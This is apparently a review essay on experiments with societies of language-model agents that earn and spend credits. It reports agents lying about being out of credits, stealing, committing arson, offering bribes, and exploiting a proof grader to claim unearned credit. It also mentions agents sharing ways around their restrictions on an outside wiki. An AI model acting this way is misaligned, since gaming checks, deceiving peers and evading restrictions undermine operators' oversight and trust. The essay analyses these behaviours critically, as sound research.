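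The mixed world's Gini of 0.59 covers only its three survivors. For three agents, the usual formula can't give more than 0.67, so the richest survivor must have held about nine-tenths of the credits. With ten agents the maximum is 0.9, which makes the Claude world's 0.48 a much milder inequality. Agents in the mixed world were nevertheless the most generous, giving away more than a whole starting balance per agent every day. (Agents also begged for credits, sometimes while falsely claiming to have none.)

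Claude's agents went further and changed the economy on the first day, voting to create a tax on inactive agents, a system of trust scores and a market for exchanging credits. Akkil and colleagues counted such votes but did not measure how closely agents followed the rules they passed.

Something other than the need for credits seems to have caused most of the violations in the mixed world. Theft is the only violation that brings in credits, but it accounted for just 24 of the 237. Agents committed arson, which earns no credits, 55 times.

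### What else could explain the violence

The prompt also required agents to keep up their "Influence" and listed several ways to do it, such as writing good blog posts or getting a proposal accepted. The same list included punching and intimidating other agents, followed immediately by a warning that physical violence was criminal. Running low on Influence didn't kill an agent, but the prompt still presented Influence as a need.

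Some roles explicitly required conflict. The conflict mediator was supposed to "manufacture productive conflict", including by physical confrontation. The intelligence specialist was told to take what it could, and the resource strategist was told to build loyalty or destabilize rivals. An agent that threw a punch may therefore have been following its assigned role.

All ten Claude agents received the same text inviting violence and none became violent, so the text alone doesn't produce violence. Akkil and colleagues did not run a world without that invitation, so their results can't show whether Grok and Gemini would have been violent without it. They also did not run a world in which energy was free. Because every world had the same economy, comparing them shows how the models differ but very little about how credits affect a given model.

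The study is limited even as a comparison of models. Akkil and colleagues used cheaper versions of the models because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive, and their version of Grok lacked step-by-step reasoning. They ran each world several times and found the same overall pattern, but the published figures come from one representative run per world. They warn against using these results to rank the models.

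### Paying to think

In the Energy Society, agents spend energy on every token they generate. The prompt is plainer and there is no fighting. The table compares the two goals that Hansen and colleagues gave the agents, with five runs for each. It shows how many of the 30 rounds each model stayed active and how much energy it earned from questions per unit spent.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Rounds active, own energy | Earned per unit spent | Rounds active, total energy | Earned per unit spent |
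|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 (4) | 30.0 | 1.39 | 23.8 | 0.71 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano (4) | 30.0 | 1.13 | 30.0 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5 (4) | 30.0 | 1.42 | 28.8 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 (8) | 14.0 | 0.55 | 19.2 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.5 (9) | 5.2 | 0.38 | 10.4 | 0.36 |

The two larger models ran out of energy in every run. They used more energy per token and also wrote more tokens. When Hansen and colleagues set the same energy rate per token for every model, the largest still used 153 energy a round, compared with 55 to 71 for the three small models. All five models then earned more than they used, so the larger models were capable enough to sustain themselves at that rate. At the higher rate, they used more than they earned, and the prospect of deactivation didn't make them cut back enough to survive.

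Donations kept the larger models running longer but left the small models with less energy. In the cooperative setting, the larger models earned back only 36 to 45 energy for every 100 they spent, so sending them energy was a poor way to increase the group's total, which was the reason for donating. Gemma, which donated the most, ran out of energy in two of the five runs. The agents seem to have treated reviving another agent as cooperative without checking whether it increased the group's total.

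When the number of questions was halved, the three small models still stayed active throughout every competitive run. Agents chose the same question as another agent more often (17.2 times per run, up from 12.8), and some idled slightly more. In the cooperative setting, two of the small models did better than with the full list, perhaps because a shorter list takes less thought to choose from.

Competition also did not make the agents destructive. In one version, an agent could spend 10 energy to spoil a question so that nobody earned anything from it. Only the 8-billion-parameter Qwen did this, four times across all runs. But sabotage also used up the agent's turn, so an agent that cared only about its own energy had good reason to avoid it. Agents had a cheaper way to interfere in the discussion before each round, where they recommended actions to one another. When competing, they more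 often recommended the same question to several others, which would have forced those agents to split the reward. They also sometimes asked for donations, which they never got in the standard competitive runs.

The discussion still helped agents avoid clashes. Without it, agents in the competitive setting chose the same question 21.0 times per run instead of 12.8. But they also saved the credits they had spent on discussion, and the 8-billion-parameter model lasted 27.2 rounds instead of 14.0. Part of the increase in clashes must come from this longer survival, because more agents remained to clash. An operator who charges agents for tokens is therefore also charging them for coordination.

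These are tiny models in a very small world, and results often vary between runs by as much as the effects themselves. The survival gap between small and large models is big enough to take seriously, but most of the smaller differences are not.

### Hiring other agents

Agents in the Energy Society earn credits according to an answer key, whereas those in the experimental market in *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) earn mainly from one another. The market's 25 agents run on five models and have five different skills, such as data science or document editing. Each agent receives tasks from a client and must hire another agent to do them. The others submit sealed bids, each with a price and a plan. The winner chooses a model to carry out the plan, pays for the computing and delivers the result.

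The hiring agent then inspects the work, without seeing its true score, and decides how much to pay. The contract sets a minimum of half the contractor's bid. The market keeps a record of how well each agent has paid and been paid. Every six rounds, it removes the poorest agent and copies the richest.

The client's reward for a task is

reward = B · m · c / s,

where c is what a reference model spends on one unit of the work, s is the share of attempts that succeed, m is a markup of 5 and B is the number of units in a contract, which is 10. Suppose c is 1 credit and half of all attempts succeed. The reward is then 100. A contractor that bids 40, spends 8 on computing and 3 on its own deliberations makes 29 if the buyer pays in full. If the buyer pays the minimum of 20, the contractor makes only 9 and the buyer keeps 20 more.

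Buyers paid less than 95% of the bid for 14% of the work that met the benchmark's standard, whereas a buyer that cared only about the current deal would pay half every time. The payment records probably help, since a bad payer may find fewer bidders next time. But language models may also just tend to pay what they agreed to, and Liu and colleagues didn't run the market without records to find out. Agents that paid better tended to end up richer, with a correlation of 0.44. This could be because honesty is profitable, or because more capable models are better at both judging work and making money.

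Buyers had the most trouble matching payment to quality when results scored above zero but below half marks. In that range, the correlation between payment and quality was only 0.16, so a contractor that improved a bad result somewhat could expect little extra payment.

Liu and colleagues compared the market with a version in which every agent did its own tasks. Trade raised quality, and each completed task was worth 1.58 times as much after computing costs. Wealth was also more equal with trade, with a Gini coefficient of 0.33 compared with 0.42 without it. Trade plausibly helped the weaker agents by letting them hire others with skills they lacked, but the two versions differ in too many ways to be sure.

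When agents could see which model their counterparts ran on, they mostly stopped trading with agents running on other models, and neither quality nor wealth improved. Telling agents to be honest or collaborative didn't consistently reduce disputes over payment.

Liu and colleagues also replaced three agents every three rounds instead of one every six, so the market could turn over almost its entire population in 24 rounds. Quality and wealth both fell severely. After three rounds, an agent's balance may reflect luck as much as ability, so the market may remove good agents and copy lucky ones. The Hayek machine needed many auctions to sort useful agents from useless ones, and there is no reason to expect a market of language models to do so in three rounds.

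### Bidding for jobs

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) studies a market, AI-Work, in which agents pay nothing to run, so their behavior comes from competing for income rather than from needing it to survive. In each round an agent either bids for jobs or trains one of its skills. Training earns nothing that round but closes a tenth of the gap between the agent's current skill and the maximum. Each agent has a public reputation for every type of job, based on its recent performance.

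The platform scores each bid as

score = q^0.6 · x^(−0.4),

where q is the agent's reputation and x is its price as a share of the client's budget. It then adds some random noise and matches agents to jobs. An agent with a reputation of 0.8 can ask for the full budget and score as well as an agent with a reputation of 0.5 that asks for 49% of it. New or mediocre agents have to be very cheap.

Chiu and colleagues tested eight language models and two simple fixed-rule programs for 100 rounds. The models' strategies differed considerably. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B won 93% of its bids by asking for only 55% of the budget on average. GPT-5 asked for 74%, won 59% of its bids and earned nearly as much in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash spent 13% of its rounds on training. Llama 4 Maverick never trained, won few jobs and earned less than both fixed-rule programs. Agents could bid low without risking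 a loss because the work was free to perform, whereas in Diagon the winner of a cheap contract could lose money on it.

Chiu and colleagues then changed what agents could see and how clients paid. When the platform published the winning prices of the previous round, agents undercut one another, and late in the run the average winning bid fell from 71% of the budget to 61%. Agents also trained less. Linking pay to the quality of the work raised the average benefit to clients from 0.31 to 0.66 on the paper's scale. The effects on prices and client benefit appeared in every variant of the market the researchers tried, but the effect on training was less reliable and depended on how reputation worked.

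The experiment also included a recession, in which most jobs vanished and the rest paid almost nothing. Agents with a standard prompt increased their training from 2.3% of rounds to 14.0%. Agents prompted to assess themselves, study their rivals and plan ahead increased theirs from 8.9% to 25.3%. Training more makes sense when an idle round costs nothing. If these agents had to pay for every round they ran, a recession would still be the best time to train, but they would be least able to afford it then.

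Overall, agents prompted to plan ahead got 14.3% of the market, against 9.7% and 9.3% for agents given two standard prompts, even though all of them used GPT-5. So an agent may get rich in such a market because it has a better prompt, rather than because it has a better model or offers better work.

### How far wealth concentrates

A single AI agent can do many jobs at once, so the one with the best reputation could in principle take all the work. Chiu and colleagues simulated this with 100 agents. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64 types, because agents could build reputations in different niches. Those agents acted at random, so the result shows only the effect of the matching rules. Language models might specialize more or less than random agents.

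In the test with language models, the ten agents' market shares ranged from 3.7% to 15.0%. This modest inequality may be due more to a limit on jobs than to the agents themselves, because each agent could take only 3 of the 16 jobs in a round. If every job was taken, no agent could have more than 19% of the market, and GPT-OSS-120B was not far below that.

Agents in Diagon and Emergence World also started with equal balances, and wealth still became unequal in both. Their Gini coefficients are not directly comparable, because Diagon's market repeatedly removes the poorest agent, while Emergence World's figures exclude agents that have died. Both calculations therefore omit some of the agents that did worst. An operator who wants to know how the worst-off agents fare in a credit society needs to include those that were removed or died.

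### Do agents follow their payoffs or their roles?

In the markets, an agent's role seldom conflicts with its earnings. A contractor that bids for work, for example, is both following its role and pursuing its payoffs. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* studies a game in which role and payoffs do conflict, but the game has no credits and the agents' survival is not at stake.

Four agents act as an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each makes one of two choices, such as whether to pollute or produce cleanly. In 41 scenarios, all four agents choosing the green option is an equilibrium. In 12 others, the payoffs favor pollution. In one of these, a trade embargo makes clean production impossible and polluting seven times as profitable as usual. The experiments varied whether agents received a description of their role's motives and whether they saw a table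 of the payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices. The agents ran on four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

When the agents had descriptions of their roles, they almost never reached the polluting equilibrium, even when they could see in the table that it had the highest payoff. Removing the descriptions alone made no difference. When the researchers removed them and also showed the payoffs, the two Qwen models reached the polluting equilibrium in 65% to 90% of cases, but Llama and Mistral still didn't.

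Removing the assigned character also made the larger Qwen much worse in the scenarios where the green choice paid best. It reached an equilibrium there 16.6% of the time, down from 96.1%. An agent that simply followed the payoff table would have done well in both kinds of scenario, so these results don't show that Qwen follows its payoffs when it has no character to play. Perhaps the bare table made the situation look like a ruthless game, and Qwen took on the role of a ruthless player in place of the one it had been given.

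These models are small, played a single round, and kept labels such as "Industrialist" even without the descriptions. Larger models with a balance to protect might respond more to the numbers. In AI-Work, agents with a standard prompt cut their average bids from 91% of the budget to 67% as clients came to care more about price, in line with the payoffs. An operator can probably rely on credits to fine-tune what an agent already sees as its job, but paying an "activist" to pollute is much less certain to work.

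### Which responses recur

Agents respond to credits most consistently by doing more or less of something they were already doing. They bid lower when they can see their rivals' prices, train more when jobs become scarce, and choose easier questions when they can remember their failures. These changes appear across several models and mostly go in the direction economic theory predicts. Large gaps in earnings between models also recur, even when every agent starts with the same balance and faces the same rules.

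Violence and generosity depend far more on the model and the prompt. The "risk researcher" in Emergence World had the same role and the same need for energy in every world. It committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude-only world, but 3.6% of its actions in the Grok-only world were violations. Changing one sentence about the goal started or stopped donations in the Energy Society, yet agents in Emergence World gave credits away without being told to maximize the group's total.

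There is little evidence that the threat of running out makes agents work harder. The closest test is the Energy Society without its surcharge on large models, where every agent could easily earn enough to keep running. The agents still attempted questions in at least 97% of their actions, slightly more than with the surcharge, when some spent their turns idling or reviving others. They seem to work because the prompt tells them to. A cleaner test would run the same society with and without deletion, but none of these studies did that.

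Charging agents to run may still be worthwhile, because it removes those that use more than they contribute, as in the Hayek machine and the Economy of Minds. But the operator has to set the charge and the pace of removal carefully. The Energy Society's surcharge drove out models that could have covered a lower charge, and faster replacement of agents in Diagon left the whole market poorer.

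## How do agents get credits without doing the intended work?

Charging agents credits to run removes the useless ones only if useless agents can't get credits, and often they can. An agent may do work that scores well but is worth little, win votes its work didn't deserve, lie about being poor, or pose as several agents at once. If it can write to the ledger, it can simply add credits to its own balance.

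### Work that scores well but is worth little

Suppose an operator wants useful posts on a public noticeboard and pays one credit per post. An agent has ten hours. A quick post takes one hour and gives readers 0.2 units of value, while a careful post takes five hours and gives them 3 units.

| How the agent spends ten hours | Credits earned | Value to readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quick posts | 10 | 2 |
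| Two careful posts | 2 | 6 |

The agent earns five times as many credits by writing quick posts as it would by writing slower ones, but produces a third of the value. Raising the credits per post doesn't help, because the ratio stays the same.

Economists call this a multitask problem. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied jobs in which an employer can measure only some parts of the work well. Paying for the easily measured part (here, the number of posts) draws effort away from the rest (their quality). Their model can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives.

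A flat 10 credits for the ten hours would remove the agent's reason to hurry, but also any financial reason to write at all. The operator would have to rely on the prompt to make the agent work, which may be enough for language models. But a useless agent would collect the same 10 credits, so the operator could no longer use balances to decide which agents to keep.

The operator could instead pay only for posts that pass a review. Suppose the reviewer approves every careful post and a share p of the quick ones. Ten hours of careful writing still earn 2 credits, while ten hours of quick writing earn 10p on average. Careful writing pays better only if p is below 0.2, so the reviewer has to reject more than 80% of quick posts. In Emergence World, a language model checks blog posts for quality, length and an image before they can raise the author's Influence. Agents can easily meet the length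 and image requirements, so filtering out quick posts depends mostly on how well the model judges quality.

The general principle is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart originally wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The newsletter post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* argues that Strathern's version can't be right, and that Goodhart can hardly have opposed all targets, since he advised on the New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting. An operator therefore needs to know how a particular measure is likely to fail.

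Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a high score can fail to reflect useful work. If the operator keeps the agents with the highest scores, some of them will have been lucky. A measure can also work in the ordinary range and fail at the extremes. An agent that writes two posts a day is more useful than one that writes a single post, but an agent that writes a thousand is not. Raising the score may also leave the work no better, since the best posts may happen to be long, but padding a bad post doesn't improve it. Finally, an agent with goals of its own may look for ways to score well without serving the measure's purpose.

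So an operator can lose value without any agent trying to cheat. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) also concludes from earlier research that the gap between the measure and what the operator wants comes from the measure, whatever the agents intend, and widens as they optimize harder. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that when a measure leaves out something people want, an optimizer may sacrifice any amount of it for a tiny gain in the measure. Its standard example is an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to circle forever collecting checkpoint rewards instead of finishing the race.

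### Votes that the work didn't earn

When no measure of the work is good enough, an operator can let agents judge one another's work. In Emergence World, for example, agents vote on who gets a grant, but a minority can control such a vote.

Suppose ten agents have one vote each and may vote for themselves, and the pitch with the most votes wins the whole grant. Four of them, A, B, C and D, agree to take turns. All four vote for A's pitch in the first round, B's in the second, and so on. Their pitch gets four votes each time, so it wins the grant unless at least four of the other six agents back the same rival. The rival ties with four votes and needs at least five to win.

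Voting honestly on merit doesn't solve this. If the six find three rival pitches equally good and choose among them at random, at least five will agree, and so outvote the bloc, only about 5% of the time. The bloc will win outright about 70% of the time and tie the rest. If the grant is 10 credits and the bloc always wins, each member averages 2.5 credits a round without doing anything useful.

Emergence World's rules make this harder. Each pitch needs evidence, which helps a little, although it proves only that the work exists. Agents can also choose nobody, which gives the other six an obvious option to unite behind if they notice the bloc. Barring agents from voting for themselves would help too, because the bloc could then give its pitch only three votes, and four opponents could beat it.

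An agent without a bloc can try to buy votes. In the Grok world, Akkil and colleagues found about 25 explicit offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, meaning payments to harm or put pressure on a third party. Across the records of all five worlds, they confirmed only two vote deals and no completed bribes. In one deal, two Grok agents traded votes without exchanging credits. In the other, an agent in the mixed world publicly rejected the payment and returned it. The attempted bribes failed because the payment never arrived or was returned, or because the target voted the other way.

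One likely reason is that either the buyer has to pay before the vote or the seller has to vote before the payment, and whoever goes first can't make the other keep its word. The count may also be too low, because Akkil and colleagues looked for an explicit offer together with matching votes and payments, and could have missed deals made in vaguer language.

### Lying about being poor

Agents in Emergence World can also get credits by asking for them. Some announced they had "0 CC" (compute credits) and would shut down unless another agent sent them 1, although the ledger showed they still had credits. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to flag suspicious messages, then checked them against the ledger because many of the flags were wrong. They confirmed 18 false claims of poverty in the Claude world, 7 in the mixed world, 4 in the Grok world and 3 in the Gemini world.

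The Claude world had no punches, thefts or arson, so an operator who counted only crimes would have thought it honest. Its 18 claims overstate the number of separate schemes, because a lie told to five agents counts as five claims. All 29 suspicious messages in the Claude world, made up of these 18 claims and 11 messages of another kind, came from about six episodes. The Grok world lasted less than four days, so it had roughly one confirmed claim a day, much like the Claude world. The figures don't show how many credits the lies brought in.

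Listeners could partly check these pleas for help, because every agent's prompt listed a credit bracket for each of the other residents. However, a bracket may be too coarse to reveal a small balance. If agents stop believing pleas for help, that hurts the agents that really have run out of credits.

### Telling a lie from a mistake

A false statement is deliberate deception only if the agent had reason to know it was false. The clearest case in Emergence World is Mira, a Grok agent that announced that its energy was at 0%, that it was dying and that it needed 1 credit, while it held about 15 credits. Each agent's prompt gives its current balance at the start of every turn, and Mira repeated the claim for long enough that Akkil and colleagues could rule out an outdated balance.

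Even so, Mira may have been following badly written instructions when it deliberately lied. Its prompt gave it the role of "behavior analyst", and the role description told it to set up trust tests and spread "strategic information".

Other cases could be honest mistakes. In the mixed world, Genome told another agent "1 CC sent" two seconds after the transfer had failed for lack of credits. Akkil and colleagues count this as deception, but an agent that had tried to pay and missed the error message would have said the same thing. They also count a reference to an agent called Lux as misinformation, because Lux didn't exist. But the agent that mentioned Lux may have believed it did, since the town hall had marked the proposal to create Lux as implemented and the surviving agents had published a letter welcoming it.

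The other 11 messages from the Claude world were about experiments in which agents planned to publish claims they knew were false and measure how the population reacted. Akkil and colleagues left these messages out of the total because whether such an experiment breaks the rules depends on the definition of a violation.

Each of these problems needs a different remedy. An agent that writes ten quick posts for ten credits is following the issuance rule, so the operator should change the rule. Genome may only have needed a clearer error message. Penalties make sense for an agent that knows its balance and lies about it, but they will do little good if it is still prompted to test other agents' trust.

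### One agent with many names

The voting bloc works only if four agents keep their promises to one another, but a single agent that can register four identities can form the bloc alone. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows that it is hard to prevent unless a trusted authority issues the identities.

Without such an authority, the operator can set each identity a task that one agent couldn't do several times at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a minute. But an agent with 20 times the computing power of the weakest honest agent can pass as 20 agents. If the tests take place at different times, it can reuse the same computer and pass as any number of agents. If newcomers instead need existing members (say, three) to vouch for them, an attacker that gets three false identities accepted can use them to admit as many more as it likes.

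Charging every identity for as long as it runs is a continuous test of this kind. This works poorly if the operator charges only for tokens, because an identity that exists just to vote generates hardly any.

False identities already seem to be common outside the laboratory. ERC-8004 is a public standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, shared ledgers that no single company controls. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the standard's first months on three blockchains, up to May 2026. An agent's owner or operator can't rate that agent, but anyone can open a new wallet and rate it from there. The study flagged reviewers as possible Sybils (false identities) if their wallets traced back to the same first source of funds.

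| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Shared funding is only a clue, since a platform might fund wallets for many unrelated users. Among agents that also had other ratings, flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of this activity may be automated filler rather than an attempt to promote anyone.

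What the study does establish is how little a fake reputation costs. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 100 and an agent has n of them with an average of m. Raising the average to a target t takes

k = n(t − m) / (100 − t)

perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 85 needs two more to reach 90. The median agent on each blockchain needed only one, which on Base costs less than a third of a cent. The registry doesn't even enforce the limit of 100. Its most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero.

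At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. The median agent on Base had received about $0.70 in payments, roughly 259 times the cost of changing its score. Xiong and colleagues did not test whether manipulated scores won anyone business.

Fake ratings are less useful if a buyer counts only ratings that connect to agents it already trusts. *AgentValve* (2026) treats trust as a network of pipes with limited capacity. If honest agents have extended 5 credits' worth of trust to a cheat, the cheat can create a thousand identities that trust one another completely, but no more than 5 credits' worth of trust can reach them from outside. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, applied a similar idea to 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million in total. In simulated attacks, manipulating the ratings that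 813 buyers would see cost about 20% of what those buyers had spent in total. This was around 23 times harder than manipulating a standard method that relies on similarities between buyers.

The more direct solution is the kind of authority Douceur thinks necessary. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes tying every agent to a human, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person. Ten positive reviews from one person's agents would then count as one opinion.

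### Leaving a bad name behind

An agent can also use several identities one after another. It cheats, drops the name with the bad record and returns as a newcomer. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma between randomly paired players. Two players that cooperate get 1 point each, and two that cheat get nothing. A player that cheats a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1.

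If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those that cheated in the previous round. Players then don't benefit from cheating, provided they stay long enough to be punished. If new names are free, a player can cheat every round, return each time as an apparent newcomer and earn 2 points a round instead of 1.

Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment at first. Suppose an established player cheats a cooperator and gains 1 extra point. If it returns under a new name, its next established partner cheats it, so it loses 1 point instead of earning 1 and ends up 1 point worse off overall. Honest newcomers get the same bad treatment, which is a loss to the society. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with a few malicious or error-prone players, no equilibrium allows much more cooperation than this arrangement.

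An entry fee would let agents trust newcomers immediately, but it would exclude those that can't afford it. In a credit society, that could include every agent that hasn't earned anything yet. Friedman and Resnick also suggest giving each person a single, irreplaceable name for each community without revealing who the person is, but this again needs an authority to issue the names.

Transferable credits make the problem worse because an agent can send its whole balance to a new name before dropping the old one. It keeps its credits but not its reputation, and it can also leave behind any debt.

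### Writing to the ledger

Every other rule in a credit society depends on the ledger, so an agent that can change its own balance gets the rewards of good work without meeting a measure or persuading a judge. It can also reduce a rival's balance until the rival stops. If it can edit the transaction history too, it can destroy the evidence an audit would need.

Checking that the accounts add up catches only clumsy changes. If an agent adds 50 credits to its balance, the total comes out 50 too high, but the total still matches if the agent takes those credits from other agents or records a payment for a bug it never fixed.

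An agent may be able to change the ledger without having permission to edit it. If it can edit the program that awards credits for bug reports, or finds the operator's password, it can give itself credits. Controlling a single input to the credit calculation can be enough, as when B deleted tests in the invented software example.

In the first Emergence World study, agents could change credit balances by voting. If 70% of them approved a proposal, an administrator agent carried it out, and proposals could redistribute credits or delete an agent. Seven of the ten agents could therefore have voted to take all the credits of the other three. No tool let agents rewrite credit records directly, so one that claimed "I rewrote the ledger" was bluffing. The second study did involve an altered balance.

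## How does such a society drift from its purpose?

Drift is a lasting change in the whole group's behavior or rules, away from what the operator wanted. One agent can raise its own balance without causing drift if the rest of the society carries on as before. Drift can begin when cheating earns so many credits that agents stop doing honest work. It can also begin when agents pick up bad conduct from one another, vote for new rules, or take on a goal that nobody gave them.

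### When cheating crowds out honest work

Google DeepMind came across the first kind of drift by accident and described it in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026). Clark explains the setup in his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 472*. A hundred agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical statements, some simple and some never proved before. An automatic grader checked each proof, and the system added every proof it accepted to a shared library. Agents could read the library, post on a public board and message one another privately. Their prompt included a warning that any agent that tried to bypass the check would get zero credit.

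Credit here was recognition for solving a problem, closer to a score than to the spendable credits of Emergence World. But agents still competed for it. Each problem locked permanently to the first agent whose proof passed, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta found that it could make a hard conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols without changing its text. The grader accepted this. Over the next 27 minutes, the group "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

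An operator who watched only the number of solved problems would have been delighted, because the agents had gone from solving one every 92 seconds to one every 48 seconds, even though the remaining problems were presumably the hardest.

Honest agents couldn't compete by working harder. Suppose a genuine proof takes an hour and the trick takes a minute. An agent that has spent 59 minutes on a proof can still lose the problem to one that has only just looked at it. Clark reports that some agents tried to stay honest and gave up after this had happened to them repeatedly. The researchers sorted the agents by how they responded:

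| Response | Agents |
|---|---|
| Used the trick and ignored the prompt | 9 |
| Hesitated or refused at first, then used the trick | 5 |
| Refused and protested | 24 |
| Never noticed | 62 |

So five agents changed course. One of them reasoned that the threat in the prompt "now appears to be a bluff", because other agents' false proofs had passed without consequences. Another watched the problems disappear and wrote, "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!" These agents acted on the issuance rule they saw operating in the library, which differed from the one described in the prompt.

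Of the 38 agents that noticed the trick, 24 refused to use it, so The Next Web's claim that the instruction not to cheat failed entirely is too strong. The agents may have refused because of the prompt or because of how Google trained the model. A run without the instruction would help to separate the two.

One objector, Prover-beta, privately told three other agents that they had been swindled, filed bug reports asking for disqualifications, and stopped proving anything until the organizers restored order. Another, Prover-rho, confirmed that the trick worked but declined to use it, then warned everyone on the public board and quit. A third, Prover-phi, guessed that the problems were there to test the agents' alignment, and demanded that the organizers cancel the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems.

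Nobody read these reports until the run was over. The agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalize whoever had submitted it. Objectors outnumbered cheats 24 to 14 but still lost because their protests didn't change anyone's credit.

A better grader would certainly have stopped this particular trick. But The Next Web reports that the researchers don't see the problem as just a bug in the grader, because each patch invites a new exploit and the cheats are faster and more persistent than the people patching. They prefer to treat the library as a shared resource that needs rules and graduated penalties, following the political economist Elinor Ostrom. The first-come rule also made the grader's failure much worse, since every false proof closed a problem to everyone else. If the problems had stayed open, the cheats would still have collected undeserved credit, but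 honest agents could have kept working.

The cheating recurred in independent runs, so it wasn't a one-off, though every agent used the same model. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, also found coordination around a scorer in a setting without a credit economy. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked.

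### What happens when honest agents go broke

DeepMind's honest agents lost the race. In a society that charges agents to run, they could also have lost their place in it.

Suppose the invented software operator now has ten agents, one of which deletes failing tests to collect credits. Every six rounds the system removes the poorest agent and copies the richest, as Diagon's market does. If the test-deleter and its copies are always richest and an honest agent is always poorest, the whole society will be test-deleters after nine replacements, or 54 rounds.

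No agent has changed its behavior during those rounds, so an operator looking for agents turning bad, like the five in DeepMind's group, would find none. Selection drove the improvement in the Economy of Minds, and it would drive this drift just as effectively, because it favors whatever the issuance rule rewards.

### How conduct spreads

The trick in DeepMind's experiment traveled mainly through the shared library. Agents that went there to learn good technique found false proofs, worked out how they functioned and copied the method into their own notes. Prover-theta also saved it to memory for future runs. (Memory can keep collusion going in the same way.)

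Removing the library would have slowed this, but it would also have hidden the false proofs from the agents that exposed them. Agents may find another channel anyway. Clark describes agents, apparently from OpenAI, that were supposed to only read the internet. They found a way to write on an obscure German wiki, where they left 18,000 posts asking for answers, pooling results and sharing ways around their restrictions.

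Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups. In the first Emergence World study, Akkil and colleagues compared how often each model's agents broke the rules when living only with agents of the same model and when living in the mixed world.

| Model | Agents in the mixed world | Violations among its own kind | Violations in the mixed world |
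|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 0% | 0.04% |

The last row is the source of a widely repeated story. The Chinese news article *AI社会实验* (Huxiu, 2026), for example, claims that Claude agents with no previous crimes learned to steal and intimidate in the mixed town to survive. Akkil and colleagues are more careful, but they also read the row as a sign that the surrounding population had influenced Claude.

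That 0.04% is three acts out of 8,168 actions. Kade, one of the two Claude agents, committed all three, two of which were thefts. Kade was also the "risk researcher", with instructions to take risks other agents avoided.

Chance could explain the difference. Kade's violation rate in the mixed world was 0.07%, or about one violation in every 1,400 actions. An agent with exactly that tendency could still go a long time without breaking a rule. The probability that it would take, for example, 2,000 actions without a violation is

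(1 − 0.0007)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.25,

or about one in four. One Claude agent stole twice, which is worth knowing, but it doesn't support the claim that Claude agents turned to crime.

The findings on lying don't support the story either. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 false claims of poverty in the all-Claude world and no deception by the two Claude agents in the mixed one. But two agents lying at the same rate would have produced only three or four such claims, perhaps in a single episode, so the difference doesn't show that mixed company made Claude more honest.

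The change in Grok's behavior is much harder to attribute to chance. The three Grok agents in the mixed world committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions, compared with about 105 expected at the all-Grok world's rate. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the more peaceful agents around them restrained them. Roles may also explain part of the drop, since the all-Grok average includes the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, whose roles made violations more likely and went to Gemini agents in the mixed world. An agent among nine Grok agents also has more attacks to retaliate against. Still, even Blackbox, the Grok agent whose role was to take what it could, broke the rules in only 1.4% of its actions.

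Violence didn't spread much from the most violent agents to the others. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the mixed world's 237 violations, while the eight agents living alongside them committed the other 21. This suggests that bad examples alone aren't enough to corrupt a society of agents.

A second study, which Emergence AI began in June 2026 with newer models, had similar results. Inc. Russia reports that some agents that committed dozens or even hundreds of harmful acts a day when living with agents running the same model almost stopped when they lived with other models. Grok's agents still broke the rules most often in that mixed town. The researchers ran each town only once, so neither study shows how often living with other models improves or worsens an agent's behavior.

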